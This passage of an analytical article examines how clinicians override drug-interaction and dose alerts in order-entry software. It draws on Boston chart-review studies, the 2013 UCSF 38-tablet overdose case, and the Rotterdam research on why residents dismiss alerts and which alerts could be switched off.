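The calculation fails because the 496 overrides were not a random sample. The team started with the practices' 1,718 prescribers, kept those who had received at least 20 interaction alerts, picked the 62 with the highest override rates, and drew eight overrides from each. If these prescribers override alerts indiscriminately, a larger share of their overrides will be mistakes than among other prescribers, and 4,770 is too high. But they may override so often because their patients have safely taken the same combinations for years, in which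 case the estimate is too low.

Suppose the 62 prescribers made a fifth of all the overrides. The total number of inappropriate overrides would be about 2,700 if 15% of the other prescribers' overrides were inappropriate, and about 6,300 if 45% were. The paper gives no information about the other prescribers that would narrow this range.

A companion study of the same practices over the same three years offers a partial check. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) reviewed overrides of kidney alerts, which warn that a drug or dose may be unsafe for a patient with poor kidney function, by the 25 heaviest overriders and 10 others. Reviewers approved 28.4% of the heavy group's overrides and 31.6% of the others'. A gap that small would lower the estimate for interaction alerts only slightly, to about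 4,300.

The 10 physicians in the lighter group still dismissed 79% of their kidney alerts. Of the 584 prescribers who received any kidney alerts, 544 had 20 or fewer, and Cho and colleagues reviewed none of their overrides. The groups differed more on particular drugs. For metformin, a diabetes drug, reviewers approved 54% of the overrides by physicians in the lighter group and 21% of those in the heavy group. The evidence doesn't allow an estimate much more precise than a few thousand in three years.

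### Approval rates by type of alert

The Boston group also reviewed other kinds of alert, including allergy warnings and notices that a patient is already taking a similar drug. Its broader 2014 outpatient study covered 157,483 alerts, and prescribers overrode about half of them. Reviewers examined 600 of the overrides and judged 53% justified. About 16% of the alerts, or some 24,900, concerned interactions, so these are almost certainly the same interaction alerts as in the 36 practices.

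*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018) covered nearly 340,000 overrides over three years at one hospital with an older, home-grown system. Reviewers approved about 60% of the overrides they sampled. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, includes these results and two studies of the Boston group's intensive care units. The table gives the share of overrides that reviewers approved in each study. Its outpatient figure for interactions is the 68% from the 36 practices.

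| Alert type | Outpatients, 2009–2011 | Inpatients, 2009–2012 | Intensive care, 2009–2011 | Intensive care, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 92% | 97% | 94% | 83% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | not reviewed | not reviewed |
| Interaction | 68% | 62% | 84% | 82% |
| Kidney | 12% | 2% | 27% | 88% |
| Age | 39% | 26% | 57% | 14% |

Clinicians who overrode an allergy or duplicate-drug alert were nearly always right, so hospitals could safely show far fewer of these alerts. Reviewers also approved most overrides of interaction alerts, but they judged between a sixth and two fifths unjustified, which is too many for a hospital to dismiss the whole category as unhelpful.

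The kidney row improves greatly between the two intensive care studies because the hospital replaced its own system with a commercial one in 2015, not because clinicians' judgment improved. The old system's kidney alerts were specific to the patient, and clinicians who overrode them were usually wrong. About half of the overridden kidney alerts in the new system concerned electrolytes such as potassium, which the old system's kidney alerts had not covered, and most of these were clinically insignificant. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, found much higher rates of both alerts and overrides in the new system.

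A hospital can change its rate of appropriate overrides without changing how well its clinicians prescribe. Adding useless alerts raises the rate because clinicians correctly dismiss them, and removing such alerts lowers it because the remaining overrides are hard to defend.

### How much the criteria decide

Poly and colleagues report that the share of appropriate overrides for interaction alerts ranged from 0% to 95%. Most of the extreme figures have a simple explanation other than disagreement between reviewers, which would make chart review nearly useless if it were that large.

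The highest figure for interactions in the review's own table is 84%, not 95%. The 0% comes from 15 overrides, all by intensive care clinicians who had given "inaccurate warning" as their reason. The table's 12% for interactions among the Boston outpatients is the study's figure for kidney alerts, probably entered twice. Another study's figures, 59.6% for an emergency department and 40.4% for general wards, add up to 100%, so they may be shares of one total rather than two separate rates. The 63.5% listed for Weingart's 2003 study appears to be the share of alerts that reviewers found sound, since they had judged the other 36.5% inappropriate. A high share of sound alerts would, if anything, make overriding them harder to justify.

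The remaining five figures range from 62% to 84%. That narrow range is reassuring, but Bates is an author of all five studies, so the figures may be similar partly because the same people chose the criteria.

Even within that group, the criteria can greatly affect the results. The 2014 outpatient study found 12% of kidney-alert overrides justified, while Cho and colleagues found 29% justified. Both covered outpatient prescribing in the same network over the same three years, with an override rate of 78%. Different samples may explain some of the gap, but the studies also used different criteria to judge the overrides.

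The share of overrides judged justified depends even more on which alerts are reviewed. In another Boston study, *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides in a newly implemented commercial* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020), clinicians overrode nearly 96% of more than 16,000 interaction alerts, and reviewers approved 45.4% of the overrides. For high-priority interactions, clinicians overrode 87% of alerts, and reviewers approved only 0.5% of those overrides. Experts generally reserve that label for drugs that patients should not take together, so hardly any override could have been approved.

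Pharmacists on a working ward can judge overrides very differently. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a study of a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts rated "very severe". Pharmacists who reviewed the overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Nearly half of the alerts were for a newer oral anticoagulant combined with an injected heparin, and physicians may often have been switching patients from one to the other. The Boston intensive care units also had alerts during such switches, because the software still counted an anticoagulant as active while a clinician was replacing it.

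The 3.2% and the 0.5% measure different things. A researcher applying written criteria judges whether the prescriber met the standard, while a pharmacist decides whether the problem is worth a call to the prescriber. The pharmacist's threshold is higher, and a busy pharmacist may let a real risk pass. But prescribers accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations, a far higher share than they accept from software.

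The German pharmacists in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) judged the alerts, not the overrides. An alert can be pharmacologically correct but irrelevant to the patient, so their approval of most alerts does not mean that physicians should have followed those alerts.

High agreement between reviewers shows that they can apply the same criteria consistently, but not that the criteria are right or that another hospital's experts would have written similar ones. The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed report kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, close to perfect agreement, but the reviewers had worked out the criteria together beforehand. Cho and colleagues, for example, revised theirs until agreement on 50 trial cases exceeded 90%.

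Park and colleagues reported much lower kappas in Seoul, 0.47 for whether the alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the response was appropriate. These values understate how often the reviewers agreed, because kappa discounts agreement expected by chance, which is high when nearly every case belongs in the same category. If each reviewer rated about 7% of alerts relevant, a kappa of 0.47 would mean that they agreed on about 93% of cases. Most of their disagreements must then have concerned the few relevant alerts, which are the important ones.

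Reviewers and prescribers also have different information. A chart shows what happened after the order, and reviewers who know that the patient did well may be more forgiving. Fixed criteria limit this bias, but they cannot supply what the prescriber knew and never wrote down. In the study by Cho and colleagues, prescribers' most common reason for an override was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Reviewers accepted this reason in only 58 of 180 cases, sometimes rejecting it because they could not find evidence in the record. Some of those prescribers surely clicked the most convenient option, but others may have known things about their patients that were not in the chart.

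### Harm after inappropriate overrides

If the criteria are valid, patients should be harmed more often after overrides that fail them. The Boston group tested this in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's from July 2016 to April 2017. Two pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides against the criteria, and in 1,636 of these cases the patient received the drug. Reviewers who did not know the pharmacists' verdicts then looked for harm that the drug might have caused.

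They found a clear difference. According to Poly and colleagues, there were 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of harm were 6.14 times as high after an inappropriate override (95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71). The rates by type of alert were:

| Alert type | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides | Events per 100 appropriate overrides |
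|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Interaction | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Dose | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Age | 11.1 | 0 |
| Kidney | 30.8 | 0 |

The headline rates of 16.5 and 2.74 are unweighted averages of these two columns, so the study's 41 dose overrides count as much as its roughly 1,800 interaction overrides. The interaction row is a better guide to interaction alerts, and it still shows a nearly sixfold difference.

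The reviewers judged that 52 of the 56 adverse drug events were only possibly due to the drug and that four definitely were. Three of those four followed allergy alerts, so at most one definite event followed an interaction override. The most common event, with 36 cases, was a long QT interval. The QT interval is the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and electrically reset, and a long one can set off a fatal rhythm, but usually does not. The team counted any heart-rate-corrected reading above 500 milliseconds as an adverse drug event, and acknowledged that other researchers might not.

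Most of the interaction alerts also concerned drugs that prolong the QT interval, and the pharmacists considered the patient's starting interval when judging them. An override for a patient who starts at 490 milliseconds is more likely to fail the criteria than one for a patient who starts at 400, and the first patient is also more likely to pass 500 whatever the physician orders. The method itself therefore produces some of the sixfold difference. The result is still useful because it suggests that the starting interval can help identify the patients for whom an alert matters, which a rule based only on the drug pair cannot do.

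Reviewers approved 82% of the interaction overrides. If patients with approved and unapproved overrides were equally likely to receive the drug, about 44% of the harmful events followed approved overrides and would have occurred even if clinicians had always met the reviewers' criteria.

Other studies by the group fit the same pattern, on weaker evidence. Wong, Amato and Seger (2017), in *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in the intensive care*, identified seven adverse drug events in a study of more than 47,000 overrides, and these were more likely when clinicians had overridden the alert in error. In the comparison of the old and new systems, reviewers found no harm after 43 overrides of alerts for contraindicated pairs, but that result is consistent with a true rate of harm of up to 8%. Edrees and colleagues found 5.1 events per 100 overrides but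 had no comparison group of patients whose clinicians had followed the alert.

One case in the intensive care study was life-threatening. The patient arrived with a dangerously long corrected QT interval of 535 milliseconds and was taking the antiviral drug ritonavir at home. Clinicians were giving quetiapine for agitation and added trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, overriding an alert about combining trazodone with ritonavir. The patient developed a fatal heart rhythm, went into cardiac arrest, and died a few days later. The reviewers called the drugs only a possible cause because someone that ill might have had a cardiac arrest anyway.

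## San Francisco, 2013: an overdose that passed several warnings

The link between dismissed alerts and harm was much clearer in a 2013 case at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). A 16-year-old patient swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one, then had a seizure and stopped breathing. A physician and a pharmacist had each dismissed a warning about the dose. Robert Wachter, who headed hospital medicine at UCSF, interviewed people involved and reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

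The warnings were dose alerts, not interaction alerts, but they appeared in the same kind of pop-up window, and staff could dismiss them in the same way.

### From the order to the bedside

The patient had NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections and bowel trouble, and had come in for a colonoscopy. He regularly took Septra, a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic that is dangerous with warfarin. In *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine’s computer age*, Salber (2015) recounts that a resident physician entered the order and the pharmacist then asked her to change the dose to 160 mg, which is one tablet.

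The prescriber typed 160, but the unit was milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the software multiplied 160 by the patient's weight. Because one tablet contains 160 mg, the number of tablets equaled his weight in kilograms. An order for 38½ tablets implies that he weighed about 38.5 kg and that the single dose was about 6,160 mg.

Accounts differ on why the unit was wrong. Salber writes that the software defaulted to whichever unit the prescriber had last used, while EyeWorld (2017) reports that milligrams per kilogram was the default for children under 40 kg. Both may be right if the weight rule set the unit for the first order and the software carried it over to the second. In that case, a patient two kilograms heavier would probably have received the intended single tablet.

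The number entered in the order, 160, was correct, which made the mistake harder to spot because anyone checking for that number would have found it. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) incorrectly attributes the overdose to a wrong number typed into a single field.

When the resident signed the order, a window warned her of an overdose. Wachter, quoted in EyeWorld, explained that the resident had dozens of unfinished tasks and more sick children to see, and took the alert for another one with no clinical significance. Colleagues had told her to "just ignore the alerts", according to AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government patient safety site. She had also just typed the dose that the pharmacist had requested, which can only have made the warning less believable. Reading the window would have taken a few seconds, and correcting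 the unit perhaps a minute.

The order went back to the pharmacist, who had to approve every order on the pediatric service before it reached a nurse, according to *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book. He worked in a small pharmacy on the seventh floor, which the hospital's own investigation later found too busy and too open to distraction. He had asked for 160, and the order came back with that number and a physician's signature. An alert also warned him, and he clicked past it. To stop the order, he would have had to notice the unit in the window, then contact the resident again about a drug they had already discussed.

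A robot, which had no means of questioning the order, then packed the tablets in sealed, barcoded packets. Skeptical Scalpel (2015), a surgeon, argues in a commentary on the case, *The downsides of automating health care*, that a pharmacist counting out 38½ tablets by hand would probably have queried them. That seems likely, but handling the drug is not a reliable safeguard. AHRQ PSNet describes a nurse who misread a correct order for 800 mg of phenytoin, a seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. She collected 32 vials from three dispensing machines, instead of the four needed, and gave the whole amount. The patient died within minutes.

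The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a shift on an unfamiliar ward. EyeWorld reports that she had given the antibiotic only as a liquid or into a vein, so she didn't know how many tablets were usual and had nothing to compare with the 39 packets in front of her. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose struck her as large and that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the first packet instead. The scanner confirmed 39 pills, and she wondered whether the patient was in a research program.

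To ask, the nurse would have had to interrupt a senior colleague on an unfamiliar ward with a question that a physician, a pharmacist and a computer appeared to have settled. Some staff also fear looking incompetent if they question an order, according to *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015), a report of a talk by Wachter. The patient did not object either. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, Salber notes.

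The barcode check could not have caught this error. It compares the packet with the order, so it can show that a nurse has picked up the wrong drug but not that the order itself is wrong. The nurse took the scan as independent confirmation of the dose. Seegert writes that the nurse, like the others, ignored alerts, but The World's account, which draws on Wachter's conversation with the nurse, mentions only the scanner's confirmation. If that account is accurate, the nurse, who had the strongest doubts, received no warning.

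The staff discovered the mistake only when the patient complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist. He then had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

### Why a 38-fold overdose looked routine

In the video interview *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter said the hospital's physicians received 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000. Calculating the number per person would require staff numbers. But if a pharmacist needs ten seconds to read an alert properly, reading 160,000 would take about 444 hours, a month's work for nearly three full-time pharmacists.

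Intensive care monitors produced another 2.5 million alerts a month, from about 70 beds. (Wachter says 70 "units", but a 2014 study that AHRQ PSNet cites, apparently of the same hospital, counted 66 beds.) AHRQ PSNet reports that the study found over 2 million alerts a month, or 187 per patient per day. Two million a month over 66 beds would be about 1,000 per bed per day, so the 187 probably covers only audible alarms. That would be about one alarm every eight minutes, close to the six or seven minutes Wachter mentions.

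The more specific problem was that critical alerts looked like trivial ones. Seegert reports that the system could not distinguish a serious error from a minor inaccuracy. The resident would have had to read the figures in the window to learn that this alert concerned a 38-fold overdose and not a dose a few percent above the limit. She had learned that reading alerts was usually a waste of time. Dose software compares an order with a limit before warning anyone, so it has the information needed to make a 38-fold excess look different. The Hospitalist points out that airline cockpits sort alerts by importance.

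In *Analysis of electronic medication orders with large overdoses*, Kirkendall, Kouril and colleagues found that prescribers at a children's hospital responded to only 4% to 10% of dose alerts, and responded less often when the overdose was larger. They may have clicked through the alerts without looking at the numbers, or many extreme "overdoses" may have been software quirks that experienced prescribers recognized. The study traced the extreme cases to eight kinds of cause and proposed a design change for each, which at least partly fits the second explanation. Trainees responded more often than senior colleagues, as they did in Weingart's Boston practices, so the San Francisco resident's inexperience does not explain much.

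The habit of dismissing one kind of alert can carry over to another. An ophthalmologist told EyeWorld that he clicks away an irrelevant alert five to ten times a day and knows exactly where to click. He worries that he will someday dismiss a valid allergy warning for an antibiotic he gives almost all his cataract patients. The San Francisco case makes his worry more plausible for interaction alerts too, because they appear in the same windows and prescribers override them at least as often.

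### Reviewers who rely on one another

Wachter describes hospital safety with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of checking has holes and an error reaches the patient only when the holes line up. In the usual version the holes are randomly placed, but in San Francisco each approval made the next reviewer less likely to object, so the layers were not independent.

Reviewers who rely on one another can miss far more errors than reviewers who judge independently. Suppose that a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse each miss one dangerous order in ten. If they judge independently, one dangerous order in 1,000 gets past all three. If the pharmacist and the nurse trust earlier approvals and miss half of the errors that reach them, the figure becomes one in 40. If the physician also relaxes because a pharmacist will check the order, and misses three errors in ten, it becomes about one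 in 13, which is hardly better than the one in ten that an attentive person would miss alone. These miss rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones at UCSF.

Relying on earlier reviewers is sensible most of the time. At a hospital that treats rare diseases and runs trials, an odd-looking order is usually correct, and a nurse who challenged every one would nearly always be wrong. Wachter told The World that staff go along with the computer because, in their experience, it is right more often than they are. But the nurse could not tell whether the physician and pharmacist had examined the order or just clicked through it. She may have counted their approvals and the scanner's as three endorsements of the dose, when probably nobody had considered it.

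In *Prescribing Errors that Cause Harm*, written for Pennsylvania's patient safety authority, Rider, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016) say that prescribing errors are less likely to harm patients because staff have several later chances to intercept them. But at a Mexican children's hospital, staff intercepted only 3.7% of the errors in prescriptions for leukemia treatment, and 94.8% of wrong doses passed through the later steps, according to Vázquez‐Cornejo, Morales‐Ríos and colleagues in *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*. More steps evidently don't guarantee that errors are caught. The person at each step needs a reason to look at the dose afresh and some information that the previous person lacked.

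### What the hospital changed

Seegert reports that UCSF has since changed its record system and internal procedures, but gives no details. Wachter wants hospitals to let staff halt a process whenever they are unsure, without penalty, which he calls a "stop the line" culture. That would have made it easier for the nurse to ask a question, but it would have done little to stop the physician or the pharmacist, who had no doubts.

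He also wants hospitals to review their alerts one by one and remove those that people always dismiss. This is sound for many alerts but risky as a general rule. Prescribers in the study by Kirkendall and colleagues were least responsive to the largest overdoses, so a hospital that removed alerts by dismissal rate alone might first remove the warnings it most needs. Raising the threshold for dose alerts would make more sense, because small excesses would no longer trigger a window and large ones would stand out.

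Another option is to make alerts harder to dismiss. *Using a computerized provider order entry system to meet the unique prescribing needs of children* describes a system at Duke University that required prescribers to type an out-of-range dose a second time, where many systems accept a click on "OK". Its designers chose this over asking for a reason because a prescriber can have a good reason to exceed the limit and still mistype the dose. But retyping would have caught the San Francisco error only if the resident had been required to enter the total dose. She meant to enter 160 and would have typed it again, but she would almost certainly have stopped if she had been required to type 6,160 mg, or 38½ tablets.

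Testing might have exposed the unit problem before any patient was involved. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter describes a visit to Boeing, whose engineers sit behind pilots for thousands of hours of trials before releasing a cockpit design. He thinks makers of medical software involve users far too little.

### How often does this happen?

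Wachter told UCSF's website that if the error could happen there, with the best computer system money can buy, it could happen anywhere. That is a fair claim about what is possible, but the case doesn't show how often such errors happen. It became the subject of a book because it was extreme. If the nurse had gone to the head nurse, the overdose would have been a near miss, and probably nobody outside the hospital would have heard about it. At the volumes Wachter reports, UCSF's physicians and pharmacists received about 2.3 million pop-ups a year. We can't estimate from one overdose how many of those they wrongly dismissed, or how many similar orders someone caught.

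Similar overdoses have happened elsewhere. PSQH's *Cutting Overridden Medication Safety Alerts at DeKalb Medical* reports that a patient with dementia died at a Georgia hospital after receiving ten times the maximum daily dose of a calcium channel blocker, a heart and blood pressure drug. The hospital then began work on overridden alerts. AHRQ PSNet summarizes a study of antibiotic overdoses, many of which reached patients and caused symptoms. Chart reviews give a better idea of typical risk. One cited by Poly and colleagues found 5.0 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides of dose alerts.

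National counts are of limited help in measuring harm from ignored alerts. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, analyzed 120 cases that came to its attention between January 2010 and June 2013 in which health information technology was involved in death, serious harm, or the risk of either. The Hospitalist's account of the analysis does not include the number of cases that involved alerts. Wachter told AHRQ PSNet that another study attributed 6% of about 100,000 reported medication errors to technology. He considers this an underestimate because if a clinician ignores an alert after seeing 57 others that day, the person reporting the error may not attribute it to technology.

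The San Francisco overdose would be hard to classify. According to Skeptical Scalpel's summary, the hospital's investigation attributed the overdose to an overly complex ordering program, a nurse on an unfamiliar ward, an overloaded pharmacy, alert fatigue and a culture that discouraged questions. Any of the first three might have led to the overdose even if the staff had received very few alerts. Wachter does not want hospitals to return to paper, where a drug order could take up to 50 steps to reach the patient, and says he would not go to a hospital without computerized order entry and barcoding.

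## Rotterdam: why physicians dismiss alerts and why few can be switched off

Years before Wachter advised removing the alerts that people always dismiss, the Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam had looked into doing so. Van der Sijs, a hospital pharmacist there, spent about six years studying why physicians override alerts and which alerts the hospital could do without.

Van der Sijs, Mulder and colleagues (2009), in *Drug safety alert generation and overriding*, counted alerts by having a pharmacy student sit with six residents on two internal medicine wards for 25 working days. The student told the residents that the purpose was to improve the software. The residents entered 515 orders and received 176 alerts, about one for every three orders. They overrode 161 of the alerts (91%), including 96 of the 98 interaction alerts. One of the remaining two led to a lasting cancellation.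 After the other, a resident used the alert as intended by cancelling trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient on an antidepressant, checking the patient's electrocardiogram, and then ordering the antibiotic again.

In the hospital's log, 20 interactions accounted for 76% of the interaction alerts that physicians overrode over eight months. If the hospital could safely switch off the alerts for those 20, it would eliminate about three-quarters of the overrides.

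### Conditions that lead to a physician's mistake

In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 papers on overrides and interpreted them using psychologist James Reason's theory of accidents. Reason's work is also the source of the Swiss cheese model. He calls the final mistake, made by the person at the controls, an active failure. Error-producing conditions, such as noise, time pressure or a badly designed screen, can make that mistake more likely. Designers and managers create latent conditions through earlier decisions, often long before anyone is hurt.

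A physician who receives an alert has to read it, understand it, weigh the danger against the benefit of the drug, and click the intended button. The active failures are ignoring the alert, misunderstanding it and clicking the wrong button. The 2006 review lists five error-producing conditions in the software:

- it warns about harmless orders (low specificity)
- it misses dangerous ones (low sensitivity)
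- its text is unclear
- it interrupts the wrong person or at the wrong time
- it makes the right response slow or awkward

The latent conditions include poor training, alerts that the hospital has switched off, and physicians' trust in a pharmacy check that may not exist.

If a physician completes all four steps and then overrides the alert, the override is a sound decision. If a physician misreads an alert and cancels a drug the patient needs, that is a medication error, yet it appears in the log as an acceptance. The framework sorts the possible causes well but does not show which matter most. To find out, the Rotterdam team needed to test the software and watch people use it.

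In *Functionality test for drug safety alerting in computerized physician order entry systems* (2010), van der Sijs, Bouamar and colleagues tested the six systems that most Dutch hospitals with order entry used. All six took their rules from the same national database, the G-standard, so any differences came from the software. The team entered 29 kinds of order that should trigger an alert and 19 kinds that should not. The best system caught 79% of the dangerous kinds and gave no alert for 84% of the harmless ones. The worst scored 38% and 11%. Rotterdam's own software, in a slightly newer version than the one its physicians had been using, scored 48% and 21%.

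The systems that missed fewer dangers also gave fewer false alarms, because they used more of the information in the database. The trade-off that people often assume between the two did not appear here. The test counts each kind of order once, however rare, so it does not predict how many alerts a ward would see.

Rotterdam's most frequently overridden alert illustrates the effect of the missing functions. ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure when a physician starts them in a patient already taking a diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water. Starting the diuretic second is much safer. The G-standard records which order is dangerous, but Rotterdam's software could not read that field and gave the alert for both orders. Physicians overrode it 312 times in one month.

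### What residents were thinking

To find out why physicians override alerts, van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts*, invited 90 residents to what they described as a test of the software's user-friendliness, offering 25 euros in gift vouchers. Nineteen took part, and the team analysed 18 of them, 12 from internal medicine and 6 from surgery. Each resident received a handover on six invented patients and entered 36 orders in a noisy room, short of time and interrupted by a pager. The team had chosen the orders to trigger 13 alerts. The right response was to override seven and change the order for the other six. Immediately afterwards, an interviewer asked the residents why they had responded as they did.

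The residents mishandled 63 of the 211 alerts that the team could score (30%). They took the wrong action in 51 cases and the right action for a wrong reason in the other 12. That mistaken reasoning could harm a different patient later. Surgical residents gave wrong reasons about twice as often as internal medicine residents, although both groups chose the right action 76% of the time.

The team sorted the errors using the engineer Jens Rasmussen's scheme, which distinguishes automatic actions, actions that follow a learned rule, and actions that a person works out from scratch. Of the 63 errors, 8 were automatic, 15 occurred when residents were working something out from scratch, and 40 occurred when they followed a rule that was wrong or did not apply. Most of the residents who made errors had apparently looked at the alert and applied a rule they already knew.

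The alert about ACE inhibitors and diuretics produced the most errors. One invented patient already took the diuretic furosemide, and the handover called for captopril, an ACE inhibitor, at 25 mg three times a day. In this case the alert was right, and the starting dose should have been 6.25 mg. Fifteen of the 18 residents left the dose too high. Five said someone would monitor the blood pressure. Another reasoned that low blood pressure was unlikely because physicians prescribe these drugs for high blood pressure. On the wards, residents had overridden this alert many times and had nearly always been right to do so. Van der Sijs and her colleagues think the residents concluded from this experience that the alert never matters, and then applied that rule to the rare patient for whom it did.

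In the captopril case, even a well-rested resident who read every word might have dismissed the alert because of past experience. This suggests a problem harder to correct than alert fatigue as people usually understand it, in which a tired person has stopped reading.

Alert text could also mislead. For a patient with nerve pain, the handover gave an excessive dose of valproic acid, an epilepsy drug that few of the residents knew well. The alert showed a maximum dose that was too high for nerve pain, and five residents relied on it. Three of them said they would check it later. With hydroxychloroquine, another unfamiliar drug, the recommendation was correct and most residents handled the alert properly. Residents seem to defer to the software when they don't know a drug well, so wrong recommendations do the most harm with those drugs.

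Screen design caused some of the automatic errors. The painkiller diclofenac set off two interaction alerts for the same patient, and the software showed them one after the other in the same window. Three residents did not notice the second alert. The team suspects they thought their first click had not registered and clicked again. One complained that there was "no button to get it back". A later version of the software added an icon that reopens an overridden alert.

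Some residents thought the decision was not theirs. Four kept the valproic acid dose partly because a specialist had prescribed it. A surgical resident said that judging interactions was not a surgeon's job. On the real wards, residents overrode all 38 alerts about drugs that patients had brought from home, perhaps because a family doctor and a pharmacist had already approved them. After these studies, van der Sijs widened one latent condition in the model from trust in the pharmacy check to trust in checks by other people, which would also describe the nurse in San Francisco.

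Physicians who said they would monitor a patient often planned checks that would not detect the danger. Four residents planned to watch kidney function, urine output or blood salts when the danger was low blood pressure. Others planned to measure the blood level of tacrolimus, a drug that prevents organ rejection, when the patient needed an electrocardiogram. The team therefore questioned whether "will monitor" is a safe choice for an override menu. The Boston chart reviews support this doubt.

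The 30% error rate does not carry over to ordinary work, because the team loaded the test with alerts that mattered and scored planned monitoring as correct when it could not check whether the resident would do it. People may also invent reasons in interviews for clicks they made without thinking, which would make automatic errors look like reasoned ones. But the residents were clearly not clicking blindly. Overriding every alert would have been right for at most 7 of the 13 (54%), and the residents were right 76% of the time.

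The residents were best at spotting the most extreme error, a thousandfold overdose of the heart drug digoxin, which the handover listed at 250 milligrams instead of 250 micrograms. Fifteen residents corrected the unit before any alert appeared, and the other three responded properly to the alert. Physicians know that even a small excess of digoxin is dangerous. The wrong unit was also in the written instructions, where the residents were looking, whereas the San Francisco resident was thinking about a number that was correct.

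### Twenty-four alerts and twenty-four opinions

For the suppression study, van der Sijs used the hospital's overrides from October 2005, when physicians overrode 1,963 interaction alerts of 86 kinds. She selected 24 kinds with at least ten overrides each, leaving out those without a full severity rating and those about dose timing. These 24 kinds accounted for 1,413 overrides, or 72% of the total.

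She then interviewed six internists, six cardiologists, six surgeons and six hospital pharmacists, one at a time. Each saw a printed screenshot of every alert, with the number of overrides and the severity code, and said whether the hospital could switch it off everywhere without endangering patients. They said yes in 145 of 576 judgments (25%). The table shows some of the alerts.

| Alert | Overrides in the month | Internists for switching off | Cardiologists | Surgeons | Pharmacists | All 24 people |
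|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin and selective beta-blockers (heart drugs) | 160 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| Warfarin-type anticoagulants and amiodarone or propafenone (heart rhythm) | 47 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Beta-blockers and anti-inflammatory painkillers | 37 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Potassium and potassium-sparing diuretics | 41 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| ACE inhibitors and diuretics | 312 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
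| Two drugs that lengthen the QT interval | 154 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 24 alerts | 1,413 | 42 of 144 | 34 of 144 | 5 of 144 | 64 of 144 | 145 of 576 |

No alert had unanimous support for being switched off. This is only weak evidence that few alerts can be switched off, because even if each of the 24 people had a 95% chance of calling a harmless alert harmless, all 24 would do so only about 29% of the time. Majority rule would also have removed few overrides, which is stronger evidence. A majority supported switching off only the alert for insulin with beta-blockers, which would have removed 8% of the month's interaction overrides. Adding the two alerts that split the group evenly would have raised this to 12%.

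Much of the disagreement came from differences in how the wards worked. Taking potassium with a diuretic that makes the body retain it can raise blood potassium to a dangerous level, and the G-standard gives this combination its highest severity rating. Internists and cardiologists measure potassium routinely in hospital patients, so several of them saw no use for the alert. Surgeons admitted that they do not measure it regularly and wanted to keep the alert. Switching it off throughout the hospital would have removed it from wards that did not regularly check potassium.

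Some drug combinations are intentional in one department but a mistake in another. Cardiologists sometimes combine a beta-blocker with verapamil, another heart drug, to slow the heart, while a physician elsewhere may slow it by accident. Other combinations arise when physicians in different departments each prescribe one of the drugs. For example, a urologist prescribes an alpha-blocker for an enlarged prostate to a patient whose internist has prescribed a beta-blocker, and neither physician knows the other's drug well. The alert may be the only thing that prompts anyone to consider the two together.

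The number of alerts switched off therefore depends heavily on who decides. Pharmacists voted to switch off alerts 44% of the time and surgeons 3%. The pharmacists answered for the whole hospital, but they see overridden alerts only afterwards, on a list. Physicians often said they could speak only for their own specialty, and surgeons said so in 94% of the cases where they wanted an alert gone. A hospital committee of mostly pharmacists would probably switch off many more alerts than one with several surgeons, even with the same patients and drugs.

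Physicians who wanted to drop an alert most often said that it was well known, giving this reason 57 times. This is a weak reason for suppression, since a specialist can know an interaction well and still forget it during a busy shift. Van der Sijs cites a British study in which 57% of prescribing errors occurred when people carried out a sound plan wrongly because they were busy or interrupted. An alert can catch such a lapse even when the physician knows the interaction. Physicians may also have learned of the interaction from the alert itself, in which case the next group of residents would not learn it if the alert were switched off.

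The best counterexample comes from her own simulation. "Well known" was among the most common comments on the alert for ACE inhibitors and diuretics, but 15 of 18 residents at the same hospital mishandled the one version of that combination that needed a change of dose.

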